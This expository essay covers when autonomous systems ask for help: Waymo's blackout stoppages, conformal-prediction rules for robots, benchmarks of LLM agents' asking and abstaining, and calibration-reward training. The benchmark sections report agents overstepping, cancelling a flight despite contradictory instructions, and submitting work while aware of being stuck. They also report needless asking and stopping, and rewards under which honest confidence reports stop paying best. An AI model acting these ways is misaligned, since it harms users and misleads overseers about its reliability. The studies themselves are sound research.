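The rule for when a car asks for help has not changed, and it may still be sensible for each car alone. It fails because its designers relied on cars needing help at different times and in different places. Zillow's forecasts had a similar weakness, since many of them could be wrong at once for the same reason. A taxi company makes the problem worse if it adds cars without adding people to help them.

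A real queue would grow more slowly than this and then level off, because a waiting car does not send new requests. In the example, about 78 cars would be waiting after 15 minutes rather than 150, and the number would settle at 100. The other 700 cars would then be sending 70 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can answer. Where the queue settles depends heavily on how often the cars ask for help.

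| Chance that a moving car asks in any minute | Requests per minute if all 800 cars are moving | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | No lasting queue | – |
| 10% | 80 | 100 | 1.4 minutes |
| 20% | 160 | 450 | 6.4 minutes |

When the cars request help twice as often, 4.5 times as many of them are left waiting, and more than half the fleet is stationary. The regulator's count starts at two minutes, so it would not include waits of 1.4 minutes. A company that monitored only stoppages could therefore miss the queue while it was still easy to clear.

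In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff would on its own. For example, if one car at the front of a junction is holding up five behind it, answering that car first might free all six. A system that treats every car as independent could answer the others first, which would free none of them.

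The threshold for asking is based on a fixed burden per request, but in a queue each request also makes other cars wait longer. A car that asks for a check it barely needs may delay one that cannot move without an answer.

### Whether the cars' doubt was misplaced

Waymo's statements suggest that many of the checks were unnecessary. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published a few days after the blackout, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now changing them to suit its current scale. It probably would not have relaxed them if it thought that assistants were often preventing dangerous crossings.

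The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they appear, because Waymo does not say how many followed a confirmation. The same is true of the 96% of stoppages that ended with the car driving on, since an assistant's answer may have allowed it to go. Waymo told the regulator that, without an expert review of each stoppage, it cannot always determine whether the help was necessary.

The cars also had reason to be less certain as the evening went on. Traffic had backed up across the city, and police were directing it by hand at some junctions. A four-way stop works when drivers take turns, but it works less well when the far side of the junction is full or other drivers push through. A car could be certain that a signal was dark and still be unsure how to respond, which Milliken called response uncertainty. If a car was as confident at a gridlocked junction at 6 p.m. as at a quiet one at 2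 p.m., it was probably overconfident.

To test the cars' calibration, a researcher would need their confidence at each junction and a judgment of whether crossing would have been safe. It would also help to know how often assistants told a car not to go. If they approved 999 requests in 1,000, asking them added little, but if they refused one in 20, it may have prevented crashes. Waymo has not published these figures. All seven driverless-vehicle companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to say how often their assistants intervene, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

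A request for help also doesn't prove that a car had low confidence. The cars might have been perfectly calibrated, while Waymo required too much confidence before they could proceed without asking.

Assistants can be wrong too. The Senate report also describes a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from one.

There is better evidence that Waymo misjudged its own capacity. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo took almost an hour to do so after requests for help surged. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the power company's estimates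 of when power would return had proved too optimistic, which may have contributed to the delay.

Waymo also had reason to doubt its emergency hotline. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. The blackout was unusually large, but Waymo already knew that its cars might ask for confirmation at dark signals and that a power cut can darken many signals at once. It had relied on its experience with smaller outages, where the checks had worked.

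### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in remote assistance requests about dark traffic signals. The company could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information and reduces the number of requests they send. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told a city hearing on 2 March that the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals during a regional outage, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

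Cutting requests may be more effective than hiring more helpers. In the invented fleet, lowering each car's chance of asking in a given minute from 10% to 8% would reduce requests from 80 to 64 a minute, which the existing helpers could answer without a lasting queue. But the cars must also cross safely without the check, and Waymo has not published results showing how well they do so at crowded junctions. A mistake in a regional instruction would also affect every car in the region at once.

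The alert is useful only if managers act on it quickly. Waymo did not cancel trips in progress when it suspended service in December, and it still had to get the cars off the streets. The city received more reports in the two hours after the suspension than at any other time. An alert at 5 p.m. might have led Waymo to suspend service most of an hour earlier, but many cars would still have been on the road when street conditions were worst.

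At the hearing, Waymo apologised for its poor communication and said it had improved staffing for major incidents. KQED reports that the company would not say how many people it had added. It also did not commit to linking its software to the city's notices telling drivers to avoid an emergency scene. A state law required driverless-car companies, from 1 July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. This requirement does not cover how quickly a company must answer its own cars.

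### Later disruptions

No later blackout appears to have tested these changes, but other events have stopped many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 left dozens of Waymos stranded. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Information about dark signals would not have helped these cars, and faster answers would not have helped either if the road ahead was full.

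Waymo has since suspended service during bad weather, as on 18 November 2026 (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before stopping service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Even so, one car blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another sat disabled elsewhere in the city.

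Five days later, Waymo announced another pause before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Taking cars off the road in advance prevents a surge of requests for help, but it depends on a forecast, which a taxi company can get days before a storm but not before a substation fire.

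## Rules for asking that assume a steady environment

Waymo's rule for when a car should ask had worked during smaller outages. Conformal prediction is a general way to derive such a rule from past cases, but its mathematical guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Later work on robots that ask for help built on the paper's system, KnowNo.

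### How KnowNo decides

Suppose someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among them as in a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities of the tokens A to E serve as its confidence in each option.

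Those confidences may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses past cases to decide how much confidence is enough:

1. People label the right option in 400 example situations.
2. The software records the model's confidence in the right option each time, however low it was.
3. The developer picks a target, such as 85%, and sets the cut-off so that at least 85% of the right options reach it.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off.
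5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

With a cut-off of 0.20, if the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is above it, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

Suppose the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, and all 401 are ranked by the model's confidence in the right option. The new situation is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a cut-off that lets through the top 341 keeps its right option at least 341 times in 401, or 85%. This guarantee depends only on the ranking, so it holds even if the confidences themselves are far too high. Because one batch of 400 examples may be unusually easy, Ren and colleagues set the cut-off for about 89%, which gave them 99% assurance that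 their particular batch would meet the 85% target.

The counting argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling past and future cases together would not change their statistics. If future cases are harder, the new case is more likely to rank near the bottom, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### What the robots achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences.

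| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen robot, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting arm, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for planning. The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because it dropped things, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that a person is available and answers correctly, which Waymo's overloaded helpers could not always do.

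A plan also counts as right when a person supplied it, so the guarantee is weak evidence of how often the robot is right when it acts alone. The kitchen robot acted without help in 33% of trials and had a wrong plan in 13%. The published figures don't show how many of the wrong plans were made without help, but if all of them were, the robot was wrong in 39% of the trials where it didn't ask.

The robot also asked more often than it needed to. Without help, its first choice was right in 62% of trials, so it needed correcting in about 38%, but it asked in 67%. In at least 29% of trials, it probably asked about a choice it had right, though some of those would have been lucky guesses between two bowls. With a worse model, the guarantee still holds, but the robot asks more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever the options were. In a test without the physical robot, it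 still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it had to ask in 86% of cases.

Later researchers tried to cut needless requests. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that KnowNo asked too often when instructions were clear, and reduced this by having the model reason about whether the instruction was ambiguous. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small planning model with a penalty for keeping other options alongside the correct one. In a simulated grid of coloured keys, balls and boxes, the penalty reduced requests from 12.7% of steps to 9.7%, while the share of correct plans stayed at 98.7%.

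### After the cases change

Suppose a household robot puts things away, and its cut-off keeps the right cupboard among the options for 90% of items. The family then moves one item in five, chosen at random, to a new cupboard that the model scores below the cut-off. The cut-off now keeps the right cupboard for 90% of the remaining four-fifths, or 72% of all items, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 28%.

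The requests look the same as before, so the model's confidences haven't changed and the robot asks as often as it used to. The main sign of trouble is that people more often reject every cupboard it suggests, which a developer who tracked only how often the robot asked would miss.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested how language models that choose from a list, for example to sort bank customers' messages by topic, perform when their tasks change. One rule they tested, like KnowNo's, let the model answer only when a single option remained. They set the cut-off on six familiar tasks and then changed the subject, the mix of right answers or the list of options. With a target error rate of 10%, the smaller of two models got 24.5% of its answers wrong and the larger one 12.1%. The smaller model missed the target in 14 of 27 tests and the larger one in 9.

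The changes did not cause all of this. The 10% target limits how often the right option is left out of the set, but the researchers counted errors only among the questions the model answered, as in the 39% calculation for the kitchen robot. A different rule, which directly limited errors among answered questions and accounted for the number of options, missed the target in only 5 and 3 tests. It was safer partly because it answered fewer questions. For the smaller model, it answered 38% instead of 54%.

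Saeed and colleagues also removed the right option from some lists, so that any answer would be wrong. Under the KnowNo-style rule, the smaller model still answered 64% of those questions and the larger one answered 73%. KnowNo's fifth option is meant to catch such cases, but it helps only if the model gives it enough confidence.

A cut-off can still work when the environment changes. Wang and colleagues took the cut-off from their grid of keys and boxes and used it unchanged in a miniature street with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Across 80 missions, 98.1% of plans were correct, above the 95% target. But the street grid was smaller and the robot asked for help less often, so the new missions may have been easier.

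One fix is to give more weight to past examples that resemble the new question. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) did this on exam questions from different subjects and came closer to the target than the standard method. This would not help the household robot, because the request "put away the mugs" is identical to the old ones and only the right answer has changed.

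### Adjusting the rule after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave up the assumption of exchangeability. Their method starts with an allowed error rate equal to the target and changes it after every outcome:

new rate = old rate + g × (target − error)

Here error is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and g sets the step size. A lower rate lowers the cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

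With a target of 0.10 and g = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. One miss and nine hits cancel out, so the rate settles only when the robot misses one time in ten. After the family moves its things, misses rise to 28% and the rate at first falls by an average of 0.009 per item. Three misses in a row would take it from 0.10 to −0.035. While the rate is below zero, every option passes, so the robot asks about everything. It takes eight more items to bring the rate back above zero.

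Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run share of misses approaches the target however the environment changes. After T outcomes starting from a rate of 0.10, the share differs from the target by at most

(0.9 + g) / (g × T)

With g = 0.05 this is 19/T, or 19 percentage points after 100 outcomes and 1.9 after 1,000. In their tests they used g = 0.005, which gives steadier sets, but the guarantee tightens much more slowly, so the share could still be 18 percentage points off after 1,000 outcomes. A robot with that setting could get 23 items wrong in a row before the rate fell below zero, compared with three when g = 0.05. Large steps suit a volatile environment, as a high learning rate does in Piray and Daw's formula, but in a steady one they make the robot swing between asking too much and too little.

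The guarantee does not apply to any particular moment or kind of task. If one item in ten is a medicine bottle, a robot that misplaces every bottle but nothing else has met its 10% target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the original because it holds only on average over the whole stream of cases.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the size of daily swings in share prices, aiming for 90% of them to fall inside the predicted range. During the 2008 financial crisis, the version with a fixed rate missed that target badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90%. However, they averaged the results over about two years of trading at a time, which can hide several bad weeks.

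### Outcomes the agent never sees

The stock market publishes a price every day, so the method can always be checked for misses. A household robot gets an answer when it asks, but if it acts without asking and puts a mug in the wrong cupboard, it may never find out. Zillow at least learned of its errors months later, when it sold the houses.

Treating silence as success would make things worse. With g = 0.05, every unreported mistake would raise the allowed rate by 0.005, and 20 tasks without feedback would double it from 10% to 20%. The robot would then ask less often and receive even fewer corrections.

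*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to feedback that arrives only sometimes by giving more weight to each outcome the robot sees. If it sees one outcome in ten, that one counts ten times. In a test on Amazon's share price that revealed only a tenth of the prices, the method stayed near the 90% target when the steps were small, but large steps made the ranges much wider.

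In another experiment, a robot arm learned to wipe a drawing off a surface by imitating a person. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the arm's estimate of its own uncertainty rose and it asked for more corrections. It asked more than a robot using an older method, which asks when several trained copies of its model disagree. Copies trained on the same straight strokes can all agree on an outdated method.

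This correction requires a known, nonzero chance of feedback. A developer could meet this requirement by having a person check a random tenth of the tasks the robot does alone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot works for a limited time, so a long-run guarantee may never take effect.

### When language-model agents ask a person

Conformal rules require a list of options and a set of labelled cases. A coding agent usually has neither and must decide as it works whether to ask a question. Several studies from 2026 measure how well agents do this, and the most useful ones count both the questions an agent should have asked but didn't and those it asked unnecessarily.

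Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five essential facts from each or made them unclear. One task was to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask questions of a language model acting as a colleague, which supplied a missing fact only if the question was about that fact.

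| | Database: gaps never asked about | Database: questions off target | Programming: gaps never asked about | Programming: questions off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

The agents solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for the missing ones. The off-target figures probably overstate needless questions, because the simulated colleague recognised only the gaps that the researchers had created. A sensible question about anything else counted against the agent.

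Claude's results show that an agent's record on one kind of work reveals little about how it will do on another. Claude was the best of the four at asking on database tasks, but on programming tasks it missed nearly two-thirds of the gaps, and almost three-quarters of its questions were off target. Its failures did not always come from a lack of doubt. In 45% of one class of them, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

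Most gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude could read the instructions for the database tasks but not explore the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts will therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or two records that disagree, so the agent should refuse or ask. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should go ahead and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

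Claude Opus 4.7 came within a fraction of a point of that score. It stopped correctly more often than Gemini (in 79.0% of the cases where it should have stopped, compared with 65.4%) but went ahead correctly less often (in 76.5% of the cases where it should have gone ahead, compared with 90.5%). Some of the failures to go ahead correctly were botched attempts rather than needless caution, so these figures give only an upper limit on needless stops.

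When the problem appeared partway through a task, the agents had already seen the evidence in 74% of the cases they got wrong, but carried on. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The models were also no more careful when a mistake would change something in the world. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of these cases, compared with 61.8% of cases that only called for a report. An agent that weighed the harm from an error against the drawbacks of asking would have been more cautious about cancelling a flight than about writing a report.

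How often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A model that always asked would have looked ideal, because every task had a gap. *CLEAT* (2026) included complete instructions as well as vague ones, and found that methods with similar asking rates could differ widely in how well they told the two apart. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that coding agents' results often levelled off or got worse as they asked more, while the burden on the user grew.

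Agents can learn the rule for asking more easily than they can learn to estimate their accuracy, which the rule depends on. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so the models should have escalated when the likely accuracy was below 75%. With that information and time to reason, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B to work out the expected loss in writing before deciding. It then made the right choice in every case on film recommendations, a subject its training had not included.

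When the trained model was not given the accuracy figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Only the arithmetic had carried over to the new subject. In the contract experiment, too, the models were weak at estimating rather than at choosing.

None of these experiments changed the conditions while an agent was working. HiL-Bench could test how agents respond to such a change if most early tasks had complete instructions and most later ones had gaps. Researchers could then measure how many gaps an agent misses before it starts asking more, and how long it keeps asking if the instructions become complete again.

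## Training agents to state confidence that matches outcomes

A rule for when an agent should ask for help depends on a good estimate of the agent's accuracy, but the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught to weigh expected losses had to make that estimate up. Developers can train a model to make this estimate through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely the more reward they earn. The model attempts many tasks, and developers reward it when its stated confidence matches the results.

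### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it declines to answer, so training favors guessing. The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training does nothing to correct it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA questions and asked for its confidence only afterwards. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly but almost always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%. The AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When asked who had won an oceanography award in 2018, it named the wrong scientist with 100% confidence.

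Their alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a correct answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Xuan and colleagues started from this reward when they trained their search agents.

### Why stating the true chance pays best

Suppose the model's true chance of being right is p. The average Brier penalty is

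p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's stated confidence affects only the last term of the expected reward, so stating q when the true chance of being correct is p lowers that reward by (q − p)². A model that states 0.95 when its true chance is 0.60 loses an average of 0.1225 per answer, while one that states 0.65 loses 0.0025.

The difference between q and y must be squared, because with a penalty equal to the plain distance, the model would learn to state 1 whenever it was more likely right than wrong. With a 0.60 chance of being right, for example, it would lose 0.48 on average by stating 0.60 but only 0.40 by stating 1.

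RLCR also keeps the incentive to be accurate. A model that truthfully states its chance p of being right receives an average reward of p², so answers that are more likely to be right receive more reward on average. The logarithmic score, another standard measure, also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. If RLCR used the logarithmic score instead, an honest model with a 20% chance of being right would receive an average reward of about −0.30. The model could get a reward of 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence.

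Damani and colleagues used a guessing game to compare two scoring rules for training a model to state its confidence. Each round had five options with fixed but hidden probabilities. The model saw up to five past draws and had to predict the next one, or it could decline by giving an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it declined nearly every time and got nothing right. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02. The game is almost pure noise, and the model trained with the Brier score learned to state low confidence in its guesses.

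The model trained with the logarithmic version still answered 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, so it did not collapse there. But when the reward was only for calibration and not for correctness, the model gave empty answers with zero confidence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues gave 20,000 HotpotQA questions to Qwen2.5-7B, each with eight paragraphs of text. The researchers kept both of the paragraphs that normally hold the answer for a third of the questions, removed one for another third and removed both for the rest, so the model had to notice whether the evidence was there. In one example, the text listed an actor's French and Italian films but did not give his nationality. The model trained with RLCR answered "French" with 40% confidence, and the reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French".

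They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six unfamiliar tests of facts, maths, science and common sense.

| | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
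| The same, with a second model trained to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lost almost no accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, its calibration error was less than half that of ordinary training, but still large at 0.21.

That average combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, the model was right 12.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.34, so it was mostly overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, and most of that error must be underconfidence because so few answers were wrong. If the error was all overconfidence on SimpleQA and all underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, the model's average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second. The hard-easy effect appears here again, since confidence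 rose by 15 points while accuracy rose by 79.

The model trained only on correct answers had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but only because it stated near-certainty everywhere and this test was easy.

The reward seems to matter more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. That prompt reduced the ordinary model's ECE on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

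Developers could instead reward an agent for declining to answer. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then made the model answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31. This reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being correct is above or below 50%. If asking for help later becomes more or less of a burden, the agent needs a different threshold but has no reliable probability to compare with it.

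The gains also depend on the model and on how training starts. RLCR reduced the error on familiar questions from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. In a separate experiment on maths, the researchers first showed the model 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis. On unfamiliar tests, this lowered ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 but also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because the model began putting stray numbers in its answers. Adding one line to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

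*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used a different first stage before reinforcement learning. It trained the model to state target confidences based partly on how often its repeated answers to each question were right. This improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without lowering accuracy.

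### Scoring every step against the final result

RLCR scores one answer at a time, but an agent doing a long task needs to know early whether it is heading for failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write two things at every step: its next action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole task would succeed. When the attempt ended, every step received the reward

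1 − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. For example, if an agent states 80%, 60% and 30% at three steps and then fails, the steps earn 0.36, 0.64 and 0.91. If it succeeds, they earn 0.96, 0.84 and 0.51. By the same algebra as before, the agent does best at each step by stating its true chance of eventual success.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table shows how well confidence at each step separated successful attempts from failed ones.

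| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, after removing what those two explain | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to successful attempts. But in ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted success better than the agent did. Lin and colleagues also found that counting steps in ALFWorld predicted success better than asking the agent. The last row shows that the trained agent had also learned something the formula did not capture. The WebShop result is the most impressive but is based on only about 20 successful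 steps.

Hathidara then trained the agent as it acted in ALFWorld. It made six attempts at each task, and training favoured outputs from attempts that beat the average of the six, either in the result or in how well the stated confidence matched the result. Across four versions of the reward, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. For an agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format, ECE was 0.43. The agents completed about a fifth of the tasks both before and after training.

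Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts ran longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Over whole attempts, the trained agents' confidence was not clearly better than always stating the average success rate, which would give a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' scores covered the same range.

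Their confidence was more useful in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of those steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The rewards also included small bonuses for varied or mid-range confidence, which Hathidara added to stop the agent from always stating 0% or 100%. Even a small bonus can mean that an agent no longer earns the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. One version added 0.4q(1 − q) to the reward, where q is the stated confidence. The best confidence to state is then (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of the true chance of success, p, so an agent with a 5% chance of success should state 18%. That version's average confidence was 16%.

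### Recognising hard tasks and failing attempts

The agent mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than to recognize when an attempt was going wrong. Training raised AUROC on the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a check where the untrained agent always chose its most likely words, it stated 50% confidence at the start of all 64 tasks.

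Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no detectable improvement from training. The comparison was imprecise because only 7 to 13 tasks had both kinds of attempt before and after training. Still, the evidence better supports using this agent's confidence to decide which tasks to hand over at the start than to decide when to interrupt an attempt.

Even the benefit at the start is mostly that training lets the agent begin ranking tasks on its first step, which the untrained agent could already do after a few steps. Attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps gave a success rate of 36% before training and 35% to 36% after it.

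Hathidara repeated the live training in TextWorld. The success rate rose from 15% to 26%, and the agent became better at telling successful from failed attempts in the first three steps. But a comparison with the agent rewarded only for format could not show that the calibration reward caused the improvement. Live training in WebShop produced too few successes to judge, and the gain for a larger, 14-billion-parameter model was small enough to be chance. These tests all trained a new agent in each environment, so they did not test whether the training carries over to an environment the agent has not seen, which is what would matter after a change.

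Training can also make other confidence signals unreliable. Before training, the spread of the model's token probabilities predicted success in WebShop with an AUROC of 0.81. After training, the AUROC was 0.43, worse than chance, because the probabilities had become more concentrated even on steps that led to failure. A monitor that relied on this signal would have failed even though WebShop had not changed.

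Zhang, Xiong and Wu's separate calibrator, fitted to records of whole runs, avoids retraining the agent, and they report that it works on new kinds of task without refitting. But it also uses token probabilities, so developers should recheck it whenever they train the agent further. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) calls it an open question how reliable such signals remain when the model and its behaviour change.

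### When a tool becomes less reliable

Suppose an agent's success depends entirely on a tool that gives the right result 90% of the time. Training with a Brier reward teaches the agent to state 90% confidence. After release, the tool's reliability drops to 60%. If wrong results look like right ones, the agent still states 90%, which is 30 percentage points too high. If the agent is set to ask for help only when its confidence is below 85%, it will proceed without asking when it should ask.

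More training of the same kind cannot fix this. An agent's confidence can depend only on what it has seen, so if the two situations look identical, it must state the same number in both. An agent trained half the time with each version of the tool would learn to state 0.75. It would then ask for help every time, even when the tool is working well and help is unnecessary. Lin and colleagues make the general point that examining the model cannot reveal noise that comes from its tools.

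A tool that returns wrong results without signaling an error can leave an agent worse off than having no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received tool results with agents that received no evidence about the task. Agents that benefited from an accurate tool could do worse than those with no evidence when the tool's results were persistently misleading.

An agent can learn to respond to failed calls if it can see that they failed. The table shows the confidence that Bayes' rule gives for the next call after ten calls to the tool.

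| Failures in ten calls | Agent trained only at 90% reliability | Agent trained half at 90%, half at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The agent trained only on calls that succeed 90% of the time sees the same failures, but during its training they were always due to chance. About one run in 80 had four or more failures in ten calls, and even then the next call worked 90% of the time. The agent therefore learned from the Brier reward to ignore such failures. A real language model may have learned from other training that repeated errors are a bad sign, but training with this reward would weaken its response to them.

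Training at two levels of reliability is not enough if the tool can deteriorate during a run. Suppose four of the first 40 calls fail, then reliability drops and four of the next ten fail. If reliability never changed within a run during training, the agent should treat all 50 calls as evidence about one fixed rate. By Bayes' rule, it would still state a confidence of 0.90, because the long good record outweighs the recent failures.

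Neural networks do behave this way. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict sequences of symbols whose rules differed between sequences but never changed within one. They then replaced the rules after 256 symbols without any signal. By the 1,024th symbol, the network's predictions were still worse by 0.350 bits per symbol, on a measure that penalises misplaced confidence. Feder and Urbanke had predicted 0.345 bits by assuming that the network behaved like an ideal Bayesian forecaster who believes that rules never change.

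### Training with different rates of change

These results suggest training agents in environments that change at different rates. An agent trained only in stable environments reacts too slowly to change, while one trained only in fast-changing environments may overreact to chance failures.

Dudley and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which a numerical relationship changed once, between the 10th and 20th of 30 examples. The networks' errors jumped at the change and then fell, closely tracking those of an ideal Bayesian method. Before the change, they were less accurate than a network that had exact information about when it would come, because their predictions had to allow for it. But every sequence had exactly one change, so the networks never had to estimate how often changes happen.

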